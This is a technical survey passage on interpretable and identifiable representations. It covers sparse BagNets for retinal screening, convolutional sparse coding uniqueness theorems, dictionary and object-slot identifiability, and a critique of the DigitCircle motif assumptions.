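Only a fixed average and the softmax come after the evidence map, so no later weights can grow to compensate if training shrinks the evidence to reduce the penalty. The smaller evidence makes the prediction less confident, which raises the classification error. For a given class score, the penalty is smallest when all the evidence has the same sign, so it mainly discourages positive and negative evidence that cancel out.

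The data were 45,923 retinal photographs from a public competition, graded from 0 (healthy) to 4 (most severe), with 15% held out for testing. The footprint was 33×33 pixels in 512×512 images. The first task was to separate grades 2–4, which require referral to a specialist, from grades 0 and 1. The sparse BagNet had an accuracy of 92.8%, compared with 93.6% for the same network without the penalty and 94.2% for ResNet-50. It detected 75% of the referable cases, while ResNet-50 detected 81%, a difference that matters in screening.

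An ophthalmologist marked the lesions on 15 test images. In the sparse network, 79% of the patches with positive evidence contained a marked lesion, compared with 22% in the dense network. Both networks' scores can be attributed exactly to individual patches, so the dense network's map correctly showed that its decision drew on a lot of healthy tissue. The ophthalmologist later re-examined the sparse network's apparent false alarms and judged that almost all probably contained lesions she had missed. This is encouraging, but she was reviewing patches the network had already flagged.

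The penalty also made the network worse at recognizing severe disease. When the task was to predict all five grades, overall accuracy was 85.0% with the penalty and 86.4% without it. But the sparse network classified none of the grade 3 images correctly, while the dense one classified 52% correctly. For grade 4 the figures were 22% and 43%. These grades make up only about 4% of the images, so they hardly affect overall accuracy. Djoumessi and colleagues attribute the failure to the larger lesions in severe disease, which the architecture was not designed to detect. The footprint alone cannot explain it, since the dense network has the same footprint. The penalty discourages the network from gathering evidence from many patches, which large lesions require.

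Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, applied the method to a harder task, detecting any retinopathy, including mild (grade 1) cases. They trained on 34,350 images and tested on 6,956 others and on ten external datasets. On the internal test set, the sparse BagNet's accuracy was 90.6%, compared with 91.4% for ResNet-50. The gap was wider in AUC (the probability that a random diseased image gets a higher score than a random healthy one), at 0.904 compared with 0.935. The sparse BagNet was more accurate than ResNet-50 on five of the external datasets and less accurate on the other five.

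Three ophthalmologists marked lesions on 65 of the test images. The team drew boxes around the patches with the most evidence, and about 95% of the boxes contained a marked lesion (the paper gives both 0.960 and 0.941). For boxes from guided backpropagation, a gradient method applied to ResNet-50, the figure was 66%. On five external datasets with marked lesions, the sparse BagNet's precision ranged from 66% to 97%. Precision doesn't count missed lesions, which the team did not measure.

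The 2025 paper also includes a reader study with six ophthalmologists, three of whom co-wrote the paper. They judged 60 images in each of three conditions: without AI, with the network's prediction and confidence, and with the prediction, confidence and up to 12 boxes. The images were split equally among grades 0, 1 and 2, and the team chose them so that the network was right on exactly 75%.

| Condition | Accuracy, all images | Accuracy, mild disease | Average time per image |
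|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 61.1% | 48.3% | 15.2 s |
| Prediction and confidence | 75.8% | 61.7% | 15.9 s |
| Prediction, confidence and boxes | 78.6% | 73.3% | 11.7 s |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from the prediction itself. The boxes seemed to help further with mild disease, but the difference between the two AI conditions was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The clearest effect of the boxes was to make readers about a quarter faster. Wrong predictions had no detectable effect on the readers' accuracy. The study was small, though, and its images were much harder than those from a normal screening population.

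An evidence map can agree well with lesions even when the network is not local. *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Disease Detection* (2025) adds attention to a sparse BagNet and reports better classification and more precise localisation than the base BagNet. But attention lets distant regions influence each evidence value, so the map no longer divides the score among separate patches.

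### Exact contributions, but no unique parts

For a trained BagNet, each patch's contribution can be calculated directly, but the features that produce it are not unique. Multiplying the 2,048 features by any invertible matrix, and the classifier's weights by the matching inverse, leaves every evidence value unchanged. One set of features might include a feature for eyes and a feature for beaks, while an equivalent set has only mixtures of the two.

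The evidence map is not unique either, because the patches overlap. With 33-pixel patches spaced 8 pixels apart, each pixel away from the border lies in at least 16 patches. One network could assign all its evidence for a small lesion to a single patch, and another could divide the same total equally among 16 patches that contain it. Both would give the same class score and have the same L1 penalty, since sixteen values of 1/16 add up to 1. Each map would be exact for its own network, but the two maps would show different numbers of contributing patches.

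Adding the evidence from each patch does not make the patches statistically independent. If they were independent given the class, the correct way to combine them would be to take the logarithm of how much more likely each patch's content is under one class than another, and add these logarithms. BagNet's class score has the same additive form, but real patches violate the assumption because, for example, overlapping views of one lesion are not separate observations.

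Distant patches can also be dependent, and a BagNet can use this. Brendel and Bethge found that their networks often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because people in the training photographs hold the fish up. Repainting the fish would not change the evidence from a patch that shows only fingers, but that patch is evidence for a tench only because fingers and tench tend to appear in the same photographs.

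## Convolutional sparse coding: an image as a sum of few local patterns

A BagNet's evidence map is not unique, because the evidence for one lesion can be divided among overlapping patches in many ways. Convolutional sparse coding instead starts with a model of how the signal arose, as a sum of a few small patterns at various positions. It then searches for the patterns and positions that reproduce the signal. Under some conditions, only one sparse solution exists.

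### A sum of shifted filters

Take a signal X of N samples, such as a sound recording. (Images work the same way with two coordinates.) The model has m filters d₁, …, dₘ, each n samples long, with n much smaller than N. The signal is

X = d₁ ∗ z₁ + … + dₘ ∗ zₘ,

where ∗ stands for convolution and z_c is a map of N numbers, nearly all zero. Each nonzero entry of z_c adds one copy of filter d_c at that position, multiplied by the entry.

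More compactly, this is X = DΓ. The vector Γ, called the code, contains all m maps, and the matrix D, called the dictionary, has one column for every filter at every position. Γ is a feature map with N positions and m channels. A network computes its feature map from the signal, but here the map generates the signal.

A sample of X depends only on entries of Γ fewer than n positions away, but an entry of Γ can depend on samples of X at any distance. For example, with a single filter (1, 0.5), xᵢ = zᵢ + 0.5zᵢ₋₁. Solving for the code gives zᵢ = xᵢ − 0.5xᵢ₋₁ + 0.25xᵢ₋₂ − …, so every earlier sample influences zᵢ, although the influence halves with each step.

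With two or more filters, D has more columns than rows, so infinitely many codes produce the same signal. Ideally, only one of them is very sparse.

### Counting nonzeros locally

For a dictionary whose columns have length 1, the mutual coherence μ is the largest absolute inner product between two different columns. It is 0 if all columns are orthogonal and 1 if two of them are the same up to sign. A classical result in sparse coding is that a code with fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) nonzero entries is the unique sparsest code for its signal.

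This limit is nearly useless for a convolutional dictionary because it doesn't grow with the signal, so it allows an hour of sound no more nonzero entries than a second. Papyan, Sulam and Elad (2017), in *Working Locally Thinking Globally*, therefore replaced the total count with a local one. A filter of length n can overlap a patch of n samples from 2n − 1 positions. The entries of Γ at those positions, for all filters, form the patch's stripe. If n = 2r + 1, the stripe is 4r + 1 positions wide, the same as a motif cell. The local count ‖Γ‖₀,∞ (read "ℓ0,∞") is the largest number of nonzeros in any stripe.

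Their uniqueness theorem states that if X = DΓ and

‖Γ‖₀,∞ < ½(1 + 1/μ),

then every other code for X has a higher local count. Papyan, Sulam and Elad (2016), in the first part of an earlier version of the work, gave the full proof, which is short.

1. Suppose two codes, Γ and Γ′, produce the same X. Their difference Δ satisfies DΔ = 0, so the columns that Δ uses are linearly dependent.
2. Put the inner products of these columns into a square table. Its diagonal entries are all 1, and because the columns are dependent, the table has an eigenvalue of 0.
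3. By a theorem of Gershgorin, each eigenvalue differs from 1 by at most the largest row sum of absolute off-diagonal entries. Filters that do not overlap have an inner product of exactly 0, so a row contains at most k − 1 entries that count, where k is the local count of Δ. Each is at most μ, so the sum is at most (k − 1)μ.
4. An eigenvalue of 0 therefore requires (k − 1)μ ≥ 1, which means k ≥ 1 + 1/μ.
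5. No stripe of Δ can have more nonzeros than the densest stripes of Γ and Γ′ combined. The two local counts therefore add up to at least 1 + 1/μ, and if one is below half of this, the other is above half.

The proof uses locality in step 3, where all pairs of distant filters drop out of the sum. It doesn't depend on how often patterns occur together. If the dictionary is known, the code is unique even when two distant regions always contain the same pattern, so the regions don't need to be statistically independent.

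### How many patterns the theorem allows

If μ = 0.1, the limit is ½(1 + 10) = 5.5, so the theorem allows five nonzeros in every stripe, whereas the classical result allows five in the whole signal. With 10,000 samples and filters of length 10, a stripe covers 19 positions, so the code can have about 10,000 × 5/19 ≈ 2,600 nonzeros.

That comparison slightly overstates the improvement, because short filters can't have such low coherence unless there is only one of them. For m filters, μ is at least √((m − 1)/(m(2n − 1) − 1)), which is 0.16 for two filters of length 10. With one filter, D is square and usually invertible, so the code is unique however dense it is. For two filters of length 10 at this lower bound, the limit is three nonzeros per stripe, or nearly 1,600 in the signal, which is still hundreds of times the classical limit.

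Papyan and colleagues built a dictionary with two filters of length 64 and a coherence of 0.09. For this dictionary, the theorem allows six nonzeros in each stripe of 127 positions. That is about 30 nonzeros in total for their 640-sample signals, compared with six under the classical result.

The filters came from an algorithm designed to make them differ from each other and from their own shifts. Natural patterns are rarely this distinct. A flat bump 17 samples wide has an inner product of 16/17 with a copy of itself one sample away, which puts the limit at 1.03, or one nonzero per stripe. The theorem allows only one per stripe whenever μ is at least ⅓. Neighbouring patterns must then be at least 2n − 1 positions apart, so they cannot touch. For smooth filters, the theorem therefore covers only scenes in which the patterns are already well separated.

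### Finding the code, with and without noise

A unique code might still be hard to find, because searching through all sparse codes takes too long. Papyan and colleagues showed that two standard algorithms are guaranteed to find it under the same condition, a low local count, even though neither algorithm uses that count. Orthogonal matching pursuit repeatedly picks the column that best matches what remains of the signal, then refits all the coefficients chosen so far. Basis pursuit finds the code with the smallest L1 norm among those that reproduce the signal.

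Real signals also contain noise. If the noise has an overall size (L2 norm) of at most ε, several sparse codes may fit, so the best one can hope for is that they all lie close to the truth. Let k be the local count of the true code, and assume it satisfies the uniqueness condition. The code with the lowest local count that fits the signal to within ε then differs from the true one by a squared distance of at most

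4ε²/(1 − (2k − 1)μ).

With μ = 0.1, this is 8ε² for k = 3 and 40ε² for k = 5. Near the limit, the answer is still unique when there is no noise, but it is much more sensitive to noise.

The guarantees for the algorithms depend on ε_L, the noise in the noisiest single patch, rather than on the noise in the whole signal. Matching pursuit finds all the right positions if every stripe has fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) − ε_L/(μ·c) nonzeros, where c is the smallest absolute value among the nonzero coefficients. If μ = 0.1 and ε_L is a fifth of c, each stripe can have at most three nonzeros, compared with five when there is no noise.

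The noisy version of basis pursuit minimises half the squared error plus λ times the L1 norm. If the local count is at most ⅓(1 + 1/μ) and λ = 4ε_L, the solution is zero wherever the true code is zero, and every coefficient is off by less than 7.5ε_L. It may miss weak patterns, but it finds every pattern whose true coefficient is larger than 7.5ε_L in magnitude. A guarantee of this kind would help anyone who wants to read a sparse map as a list of findings, but few learned networks have one.

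In simulations with the two-filter dictionary and low noise, matching pursuit found the right positions for local counts up to about 40 and basis pursuit up to about 20, although the theorems guarantee this only up to 6 and 4, respectively. The theorems must hold for the worst possible arrangement of patterns, whereas the simulations used random arrangements.

### Why patches cannot be coded separately

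Before the convolutional model became practical, people usually cut an image into small patches and found a sparse code for each patch separately. This approach treats the patches as independent, and it fails under the convolutional model even if the dictionary is known.

The m filters in their central position are not enough to code every patch, because a patch often contains only the end of one filter and the beginning of another, and neither piece is in that dictionary. A dictionary of all (2n − 1)m truncated versions includes these pieces, but Papyan and colleagues point out that the most extreme versions overlap the patch in a single sample, where all filters look alike. If a patch is zero except at its first sample, that value could be the last sample of any filter, and we can identify the filter only by looking at the neighbouring patch.

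Using patches that don't overlap doesn't help, because one pattern can lie across the boundary between them and make their contents dependent.

The computation can still be done patch by patch if the results are made to agree. Papyan and colleagues give an algorithm that estimates a stripe for every patch, averages the estimates where stripes overlap, and repeats with a correction for the remaining disagreement. It converges to the same answer as basis pursuit on the whole signal, and every step except the averaging is local.

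The damage is worse when the filters have to be learned too. Bristow and Lucey (2014), in *Optimization Methods for Convolutional Sparse Coding*, note that many elements of a dictionary learned from separate patches are shifted copies of one another. A 10-sample pattern can overlap a 10-sample patch in 19 ways, and a 10×10 pattern can overlap a 10×10 patch in 19² = 361 ways. A patch dictionary may need an element for each of these alignments, while a convolutional dictionary needs one filter, because the map records the position. Counting the patch dictionary's elements would therefore greatly overestimate how many kinds of pattern the images contain.

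To learn the filters, one minimises

½‖X − Σ d_c ∗ z_c‖² + β Σ‖z_c‖₁, with ‖d_c‖ ≤ 1 for every filter,

usually by updating the maps with the filters fixed, then the filters with the maps fixed. The limit on the filters' length prevents training from lowering the L1 penalty by rescaling alone. Each of the two updates is a convex problem, but the two together are not, so the procedure may end in a local minimum. Bristow and Lucey report that repeated runs reach solutions of similar quality with slightly different filters. That is reassuring for compression, but it leaves open whether any of the runs found the true filters.

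### Identifying the dictionary

The uniqueness theorem assumes that the dictionary of filters, D, is known. It guarantees that a signal has only one sparse representation in D, but a different dictionary might represent all the signals just as sparsely. For a feature to be identifiable in the sense of the digit-circle task, the dictionary must also be unique.

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, studied when sparse data determine a general dictionary. Suppose the data are y = Aa, where A has m columns and each code a has at most k nonzeros, and suppose A never maps two different codes of this kind to the same y (the spark condition). If the data contain enough varied codes, then any other dictionary of the same size that reproduces all the data with at most k nonzeros per sample must equal A up to the order and scaling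 of its columns, and its codes must equal the original codes up to the corresponding reordering and rescaling of their entries.

The argument is easiest to see for k = 1, where each sample is a multiple of one column of A. Suppose there is one sample for each column, and another dictionary B also represents each sample with one column. Two samples cannot use the same column of B, because they would then be multiples of each other, which the spark condition forbids. So B has the same columns as A, rescaled and reordered. For k = 2, the samples that use a particular pair of columns lie in a plane. With enough samples in each plane, pairs of columns of B must span the same planes, and the lines where these planes intersect give the individual columns.

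This requires data for every plane. In one version of the theorem, k + 1 random samples for each possible set of k columns are enough, with probability 1. With 100 columns and k = 5, there are 75 million sets, so this takes 450 million samples. Hillar and Sommer show only that these numbers are sufficient, so fewer may be enough. The data must be varied but need not be statistically independent, since some combinations can be far more common than others as long as all of them occur. A collection of photographs in which fingers and tench only appear together would not meet this condition.

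The theorem doesn't exploit convolution. The two-filter dictionary of Papyan and colleagues has 1,280 columns, so there are about 6 × 10¹⁵ possible sets of six nonzeros, even though only two filters are unknown. The theorem also assumes noiseless data and a learner that reproduces every sample exactly using at most k nonzeros. Sparse autoencoders, which learn dictionaries for a network's activations, only approximate their data.

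Hillar and Sommer also describe a case in which the codes are more informative than the dictionary. Earlier researchers had compressed 16×16 patches of natural images to half their size by multiplying them with a random matrix, then learned a sparse dictionary from the result. Its elements looked like noise, but when the researchers correlated each entry of the codes with the original patches, the familiar small oriented edges appeared. The codes were the same up to order and scale, as the theorem predicts for sparse data, while the dictionary included the effect of the random matrix. A dictionary element that looks like noise may therefore still correspond to a meaningful pattern in the original images.

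### Anchor features

Adding up filters is a poor model for many kinds of data. *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding* (Moran, Sridhar and colleagues, 2021) replaces the sum with a neural network. The network generates each observation, a list of measurements such as one person's ratings of many films, from a smaller number of hidden factors. Each measurement depends on only a few factors, and on the same few for every person. The connections from factors to measurements are therefore sparse, but all the factors can be active at once.

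The main condition is that each factor has at least two anchor features, measurements that depend only on that factor and in the same way. If the anchors are known, each factor can be identified up to an invertible rescaling, without mixing in other factors. Under further conditions on the network, one can also find the anchors from the data, because two anchors of the same factor covary with all the other measurements in the same pattern. The factors may be correlated, whereas many earlier results required them to be independent.

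The team tested this with two factors with a correlation of 0.6 and seven noisy measurements: z₁, 2z₁, 3z₁², 4z₂, 5z₂, 6 sin z₂ and 7z₁z₂. Their model, which allowed up to five factors, switched off three and recovered the two true ones. A standard variational autoencoder, which has no sparse connections, recovered the second factor fairly well but not the first. The example does not strictly meet the anchor condition, since z₁ and 2z₁ are proportional rather than equal. *Nonlinear multi-study sparse factor analysis* (2026) proves a version that allows a constant factor between two anchors, but requires each anchor to rise or fall steadily with its factor.

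Moran and colleagues say their model is unsuitable for images. No pixel can serve as an anchor, because the same pixel may be part of a three in one image and blank background in the next, whereas a film is the same film for everyone.

### Object slots

*Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) lets the connections change from image to image. In its model, a scene has a fixed number of objects, and each object has a slot, a group of numbers describing properties such as position and colour. A smooth, invertible function turns the slots into an image. This function must meet two conditions.

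The first is compositionality, which means that in any given image, each pixel depends on at most one slot. Formally, let I_k(z) be the set of pixels with a nonzero derivative with respect to slot k. The sets for different slots must not overlap, but they can move as the objects move.

The second condition, irreducibility, prevents one slot from holding two objects. The rank of a group of pixels is the number of independent ways small changes to the slot can alter them. An object is irreducible if, however its pixels are split into two groups, the rank of the whole object is less than the sum of the two groups' ranks. For example, if one number sets the brightness of an entire disc, the whole disc and each half have rank 1, and 1 < 1 + 1. But if the slot contains a separate brightness for each half, the whole disc has rank 2 = 1 + 1, so the slot describes two objects.

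Brady and colleagues prove that if a learner encodes images invertibly and without abrupt jumps, and its own decoder is compositional, then each of its slots corresponds to exactly one true slot, up to an invertible change of the numbers inside it. They argue that a learned slot covering one whole object and part of another wouldn't have enough numbers to describe both. Some information about the second object's pixels would have to be in another slot, so those pixels would depend on two slots, which would violate compositionality.

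Objects need not be statistically independent in this model either. Cups may usually stand on saucers, as long as every combination of slot values remains possible. The data must therefore include unusual combinations, even if they are rare, as in Hillar and Sommer's theorem. The model does not allow a pixel to depend on two objects, as happens with a shadow or a reflection, and an object hidden behind another cannot be recovered from the image. Convolutional sparse coding allows patterns to overlap, but only if their values add.

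Based on the theorem, practitioners can check how well a model reconstructs images and how far its decoder departs from compositionality. Brady and colleagues found that, on image data, existing object-learning models that did better on both measures also recovered the true slots better. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (2023) builds on this result and gives further conditions under which an autoencoder also handles object combinations missing from its training data.

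### Does sparsity make filters local?

Locality is an assumption in all the models above that deal with images or sound. A well-known experiment suggests that sparsity might produce locality without that assumption. As Bristow and Lucey recount, Olshausen and Field (1996) learned a sparse dictionary from patches of natural images, without requiring its elements to be small. The elements were edges at various scales and orientations, much like the receptive fields of neurons in the primary visual cortex. Many people concluded that sparsity makes such filters local.

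Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, showed that local filters can also appear without a sparsity penalty. They trained small networks to distinguish two kinds of synthetic one-dimensional signal, one correlated over short distances and the other over longer ones. Each neuron could use the whole signal. The signals' statistics were the same at all positions, and distant positions were nearly independent.

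Whether the filters became local depended on the distribution of values at a single position, particularly its excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a Gaussian, positive for heavy-tailed distributions, and −2, the lowest possible value, for a variable that is always −1 or 1. For a single neuron, the analysis predicts a wave across the whole input if excess kurtosis is positive enough, and a local filter if it is negative enough, because weights that are already large in some neighbourhood then grow faster than the others early in training. Simulations matched these predictions, and for data with values of −1 and 1, the theory also predicted exactly where the filter would peak in 26 of 28 runs. Networks with ten neurons learned sharply local filters at an excess kurtosis of −0.93 and slowly varying waves at 3.28. When the second layer could also learn, however, some filters stayed wave-like even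 with negative kurtosis.

Near-independence of distant regions is therefore not enough to produce local filters, since Gaussian signals can also have this property and the single neuron learned waves from them. The learning rule also matters. Independent component analysis, which finds the least Gaussian combinations of the inputs, learned local filters from data with an excess kurtosis of 7.66, although the theory predicts that the single neuron would not. These results come from simple synthetic data, and the filters were local but lacked the orientations that Olshausen and Field found. The results therefore do not show that the visual cortex works without a pressure towards sparsity.

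Sparse weights don't guarantee local filters either. In *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields*, Redman, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained fully connected networks on 32×32 photographs, removed the smallest 30% of the weights, and retrained. After ten rounds, 2.8% of the weights remained, and in many neurons they formed compact local patches. Removing weights at random produced much less local structure at the same sparsity. The team also removed the smallest weights from networks trained on Gaussian images, which had the same means and pairwise correlations as the photographs but no sharp edges. These networks became just as sparse, but their remaining weights were scattered across the image.

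## The digit-circle task: when separate regions are also independent

Sparse coding and related methods recover patterns from the data alone, but they require the patterns to combine in a restricted way, such as by addition. Gupta and colleagues drop that restriction and use labels instead. In DigitCircle, their task of reading a ring of digits counterclockwise, the learner gets images with the correct sequences and must learn from these that the images contain digits.

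### Learning a detector from labels alone

The true process is f* = h* ∘ g*, the local detector g* followed by the map h* from motifs to the label. The map h* can be any function. The learner can check its own pair, ĝ and ĥ, only by the end-to-end error, which is how often ĥ(ĝ(x)) differs from the label.

Gupta and colleagues describe the origin of the data in the opposite direction, as x ← m* → y*. The layout m* comes first and fixes which digits appear and where, and the image x and the label y* each depend on it. Both descriptions can be true only if the image determines its layout, which rules out a digit so blurred that it could be a three or an eight. The arrows also mean that once the layout is fixed, nothing else about the image, such as stroke thickness, is related to the label.

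Locality limits what each of ĝ's marks can depend on, and the density limit keeps the marks few, but neither forces them to stand for digits, because ĥ can adapt to whatever code ĝ uses. Any model that learns both concepts and the rule linking them to labels has the same problem. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) uses the term "joint reasoning shortcut" for cases where wrong concepts, a wrong rule or both still lead to correct labels. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) derived conditions under which one can identify both the concepts and the rule. In their experiments, existing methods often failed to meet these conditions, even with several remedies combined. Gupta and colleagues add three assumptions to locality and sparsity for the same purpose, to make the motifs in an image identifiable.

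### Non-Overlapping: room around every digit

The Non-Overlapping assumption is that motif cells never overlap. If p₂(i) is the cell around position i, then for every image that can occur and every two motif positions i and j in it,

p₂(i) ∩ p₂(j) = ∅.

Cells are 4r + 1 positions wide, so they are disjoint exactly when their centres differ by at least 4r + 1 in some coordinate. With r = 8, that is 33 pixels. Digits centred at (20, 20) and (45, 45) have overlapping cells because their centres differ by only 25 in each coordinate.

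An offset of 17 would make the two footprints disjoint. The assumption requires nearly twice that because ĝ may put its mark anywhere in the cell. The receptive field of an output at the edge of the cell extends up to 3r = 24 pixels from the digit's centre, so the receptive fields that include any part of the digit together cover an area of 49×49 pixels. Non-Overlapping keeps every other digit's footprint out of this area. Each of these receptive fields then contains only one digit and some background, so the output's mark cannot depend on a neighbouring digit. Without this separation, if a four and a nine were side by side, a detector could learn to mark the pair once and skip the nine.

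DigitCircle images with six digits probably violate this condition often, and one such image is enough for the dataset to fail it, because the condition covers every image that can occur. If every digit's window has to fit inside the 100×100 image, the circle's radius can be at most about 42 pixels. Five evenly spaced digits fit at any rotation if the radius is at least 40. Six need a radius of at least 38, and even then they fit only when two of them lie almost exactly left and right of the centre, or above and below it. Gupta and colleagues also describe the circle only as rough and give no minimum spacing.

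Non-Overlapping is also hard to satisfy outside this task. It requires at least 2r pixels of background between two footprints, which is nearly the width of a footprint. Characters in a line of print are much closer together, so the assumption presumably rules out the typeset formulas that Gupta and colleagues use in another experiment. They say that their assumptions do not fit RNA splicing, mainly because of Non-Overlapping and the next assumption, Motif-Sufficiency.

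### Motif-Sufficiency: independent contents, given the layout

Motif-Sufficiency is the assumption that makes separate regions statistically independent. It states that for a given layout m, the probability of an image is a product,

P(x | g*(x) = m) = [∏ P_c(x[p(i)])] · P_b(x[r(m)]).

The product in brackets has one factor for each motif in the layout, where i is the motif's position and c is its kind. P_c is the distribution of windows that contain a motif of kind c. r(m) is the set of pixels outside every motif's footprint, and P_b is the distribution of the background. For an image with a zero, a two and a seven, the probability is P₀ of one window, times P₂ of another, times P₇ of the third, times P_b of the remaining 9,133 pixels.

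Once we know that a window holds a seven, its pixels don't depend on anything else, including where the seven is, which other digits are present, how those digits look or what the background is like. Gupta and colleagues compare this to the assumption behind hidden Markov models, where each observation depends only on the hidden state at that moment.

DigitCircle probably satisfies the factorisation, since a program places the digits and adds noise to the image before and after placing them. The factorisation holds if the noise is independent from pixel to pixel. Many natural images would violate it. For example, if one person wrote all the digits in an image, a thick three would make a thick seven more likely. The shared brightness in the weather example also violates the factorisation, by making all the windows lighter or darker together.

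The formula assumes less independence within the background. P_b is a single joint distribution over all background pixels, so distant patches of background can be correlated with each other, though not with any digit. But the proof of the identifiability theorem seems to need a stronger assumption, since one step treats the background right around a motif as independent of everything further away.

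### A background that is darker on one side

Gupta and colleagues also require the background to be translationally invariant, meaning that any group of background pixels has the same joint distribution wherever in the image it lies. For every set of positions L and every shift o that keeps the set inside the image,

P_b(x[L]) = P_b(x[L + o]).

This holds for data cut at random from something larger, such as stretches of RNA from a genome or snippets of text from a book. It does not hold for most photographs, which tend to have sky at the top and ground at the bottom.

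To explain why they need this condition, Gupta and colleagues describe a variant of DigitCircle in which one digit always appears on the left and is not part of the label. ĝ applies the same local function everywhere, so whether it marks a digit cannot depend on the digit's position. Because it has to mark the digits that determine the label, it also marks the irrelevant one, even though the label can be predicted without it.

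If the background is darker on the left, a detector centred exactly on a digit still gets no information about its position, because by Motif-Sufficiency the window looks the same on both sides. But a detector slightly off centre also covers some of the background. At 8 pixels off, 8 of its 17 columns are background, which is enough to distinguish dark from light. It can then mark only the digits on light backgrounds. The sequences are all still correct, but the map is missing a digit in every image.

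This example does not violate locality, and the learner can still match the true density by increasing activation elsewhere to offset the reduction here. The background gave a local detector some information about global position. Zero padding can have a similar effect near the border.

### The layout itself can be correlated

The independence in Motif-Sufficiency is conditional on the layout. To get the probability of an image without knowing its layout, one averages over all possible layouts:

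P(x) = Σₘ P(x | g*(x) = m) · P_m(m).

P_m is the distribution of layouts, and Motif-Sufficiency does not restrict it. In DigitCircle, it contains strong correlations. All the digits in an image are different, so if one window contains a three, the probability that another digit is also a three falls from 1/10 to 0, and the probability that it is a seven rises to 1/9. The positions are also correlated because the digits form a ring, so the positions of any three digits suggest roughly where the others might be.

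The contents of two windows in DigitCircle are therefore statistically dependent, even though the windows share no pixels. The assumption is only that all of this dependence comes from the layout. Seeing the three's window helps us predict which digit is in the other window, but once we know which digit that is, it doesn't help us predict how that digit looks.

This makes the assumption much more plausible than full independence, which would exclude nearly every interesting task. Letters in a word are far from independent, but once we know two adjacent printed letters and their font, the exact shape of one may be of little help in predicting the exact shape of the other. The font has to be the same throughout the data, or it becomes another common cause of the letters' shapes.

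### α-Motif-Necessity: every kind of motif must matter

The learner can only learn distinctions that affect the label. If the label were just the number of digits in the image, the learner would have to find every digit but could never learn to distinguish threes from sevens. If the label were the smallest digit, eights and nines would never affect it, because every image contains at least three different digits, so the smallest is at most seven.

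A change of layout must change the label, and the changed layout must also occur reasonably often in the data. If it were rare, a learner could confuse the two layouts and hardly ever be wrong. Gupta and colleagues combine both conditions in a flow problem. One kind of change is replacing a three with a seven in the same place.

1. List every possible layout twice, once on the left and once on the right.
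2. Give each layout m on the left a supply of P_m(m), and let its copy on the right receive at most P_m(m).
3. Connect m₁ on the left to m₂ on the right if the change turns m₁ into m₂ and the two have different labels, so that h*(m₁) ≠ h*(m₂).
4. Send as much flow as possible from left to right along these connections.

The assumption requires the total flow to be at least α for every deletion of one kind of motif and every replacement of one kind by another. A higher α means that confusing two kinds of motif, or missing one, leads to wrong labels more often. Gupta and colleagues compare the assumption to the requirement in linear regression that no explanatory variable be an exact combination of the others.

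The limit on what each layout can receive is essential. The paper's counterexample has only two layouts, with probabilities of 99.99% and 0.01% and different labels. Without the limit, the common layout could send all its flow to the rare one, giving α = 0.9999. Yet a learner could mark nothing and always give the common label. It would be wrong on one image in 10,000 while missing essentially every motif. With the limit, the flow is at most 0.0001, which correctly indicates that the labels provide almost no information about the motif.

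In DigitCircle, replacing a three with a seven always changes the sequence, but it is possible only in images that contain a three and no seven, because no digit appears twice. If images with three, four, five and six digits are equally common, 26% of images meet this condition. Each of these layouts has an equally likely partner with a seven in place of the three, so the flow is 0.26. Deleting a three is possible only if the image has at least four digits, which limits the flow to 0.375. These figures are consistent with Gupta and colleagues' statement that they can prove an α above 0.25 for DigitCircle.

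The full definition, however, also includes changes that both move and replace the digit. These changes rule out the off-grid code, in which the learner marks threes at a grid point and sevens one pixel to the right of it. If a three can occur at some position and a seven can occur one pixel to the left of that position, the learner marks both in the same place, and ĥ cannot distinguish them.

The definition covers moves of up to 4r pixels in each coordinate, which is 32 in DigitCircle. A digit in the lower right of the ring cannot move 32 pixels right and 32 down without leaving the ring, and often the image. For this change, the flow must be well below 0.26. So an α above 0.25 seems right for changes that leave the digit in place, but not for every change in the formal definition. The assumption can still hold, but with a smaller α and a weaker guarantee.

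α-Motif-Necessity also limits how strongly the layout can be correlated. If threes and sevens only ever appeared together, deleting a seven would give a layout that never occurs, the flow would be zero, and the labels could not show that the two digits are separate motifs. The uniqueness theorem for learned dictionaries also needs varied combinations.

Both layouts have to occur somewhere in the data, but the learner doesn't need to see matched pairs of images that differ in a single digit. Gupta and colleagues contrast this with a result by Ahuja and colleagues (2022), which requires the observed data to include the effects of changing only some of the hidden variables.

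### Is a region without activations irrelevant?

Gupta and colleagues argue that a sparse local map has an advantage over saliency maps and attention weights because, if a region has no activations, one can claim that it is "not relevant to the output prediction" regardless of the rest of the input. They call this unconditional independence and attribute it to sparsity and locality. The claim is about the network, so it concerns functional independence and does not depend on the three assumptions about the data. It is largely right, but it needs two qualifications.

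The first concerns the region's border. Suppose a digit lies across the edge of a region and the detector marks it just outside. The region contains no activations, but half of the digit's pixels are in it, and erasing them could change the prediction. Similarly, the detector's input at a position just inside the region includes pixels outside it, and changing those pixels could produce an activation inside.

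The claim therefore needs a margin. Take a block of 49×49 positions that are all zero, with r = 8. The inner 33×33 positions depend only on pixels in the block, so they stay zero whatever changes outside it. The other 1,312 positions, more than half of the block, also depend on pixels outside it and could become nonzero. Only the central 17×17 pixels are inputs to the inner positions alone. These 289 pixels, about 12% of the block, are therefore the only ones guaranteed not to contribute to any activation, whatever changes outside the block.

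Even this guarantee holds only while the central pixels leave the map at zero, and a new digit drawn in the centre of the block would change the prediction. If the central pixels were replaced with any others that also leave the map at zero, the prediction would stay the same whatever the rest of the image contained. A saliency map cannot guarantee this.

The other qualification is that zero activations also carry information, because the second network, ĥ, receives the whole map, including the empty parts. For an image labelled 072634, the sequence stops after six digits because there is no seventh. In a network that looks for signs of disease, a healthy scan might produce no activations. The claim would then imply that no region of the scan is relevant to the prediction "healthy", but that prediction depends on every region being free of disease.

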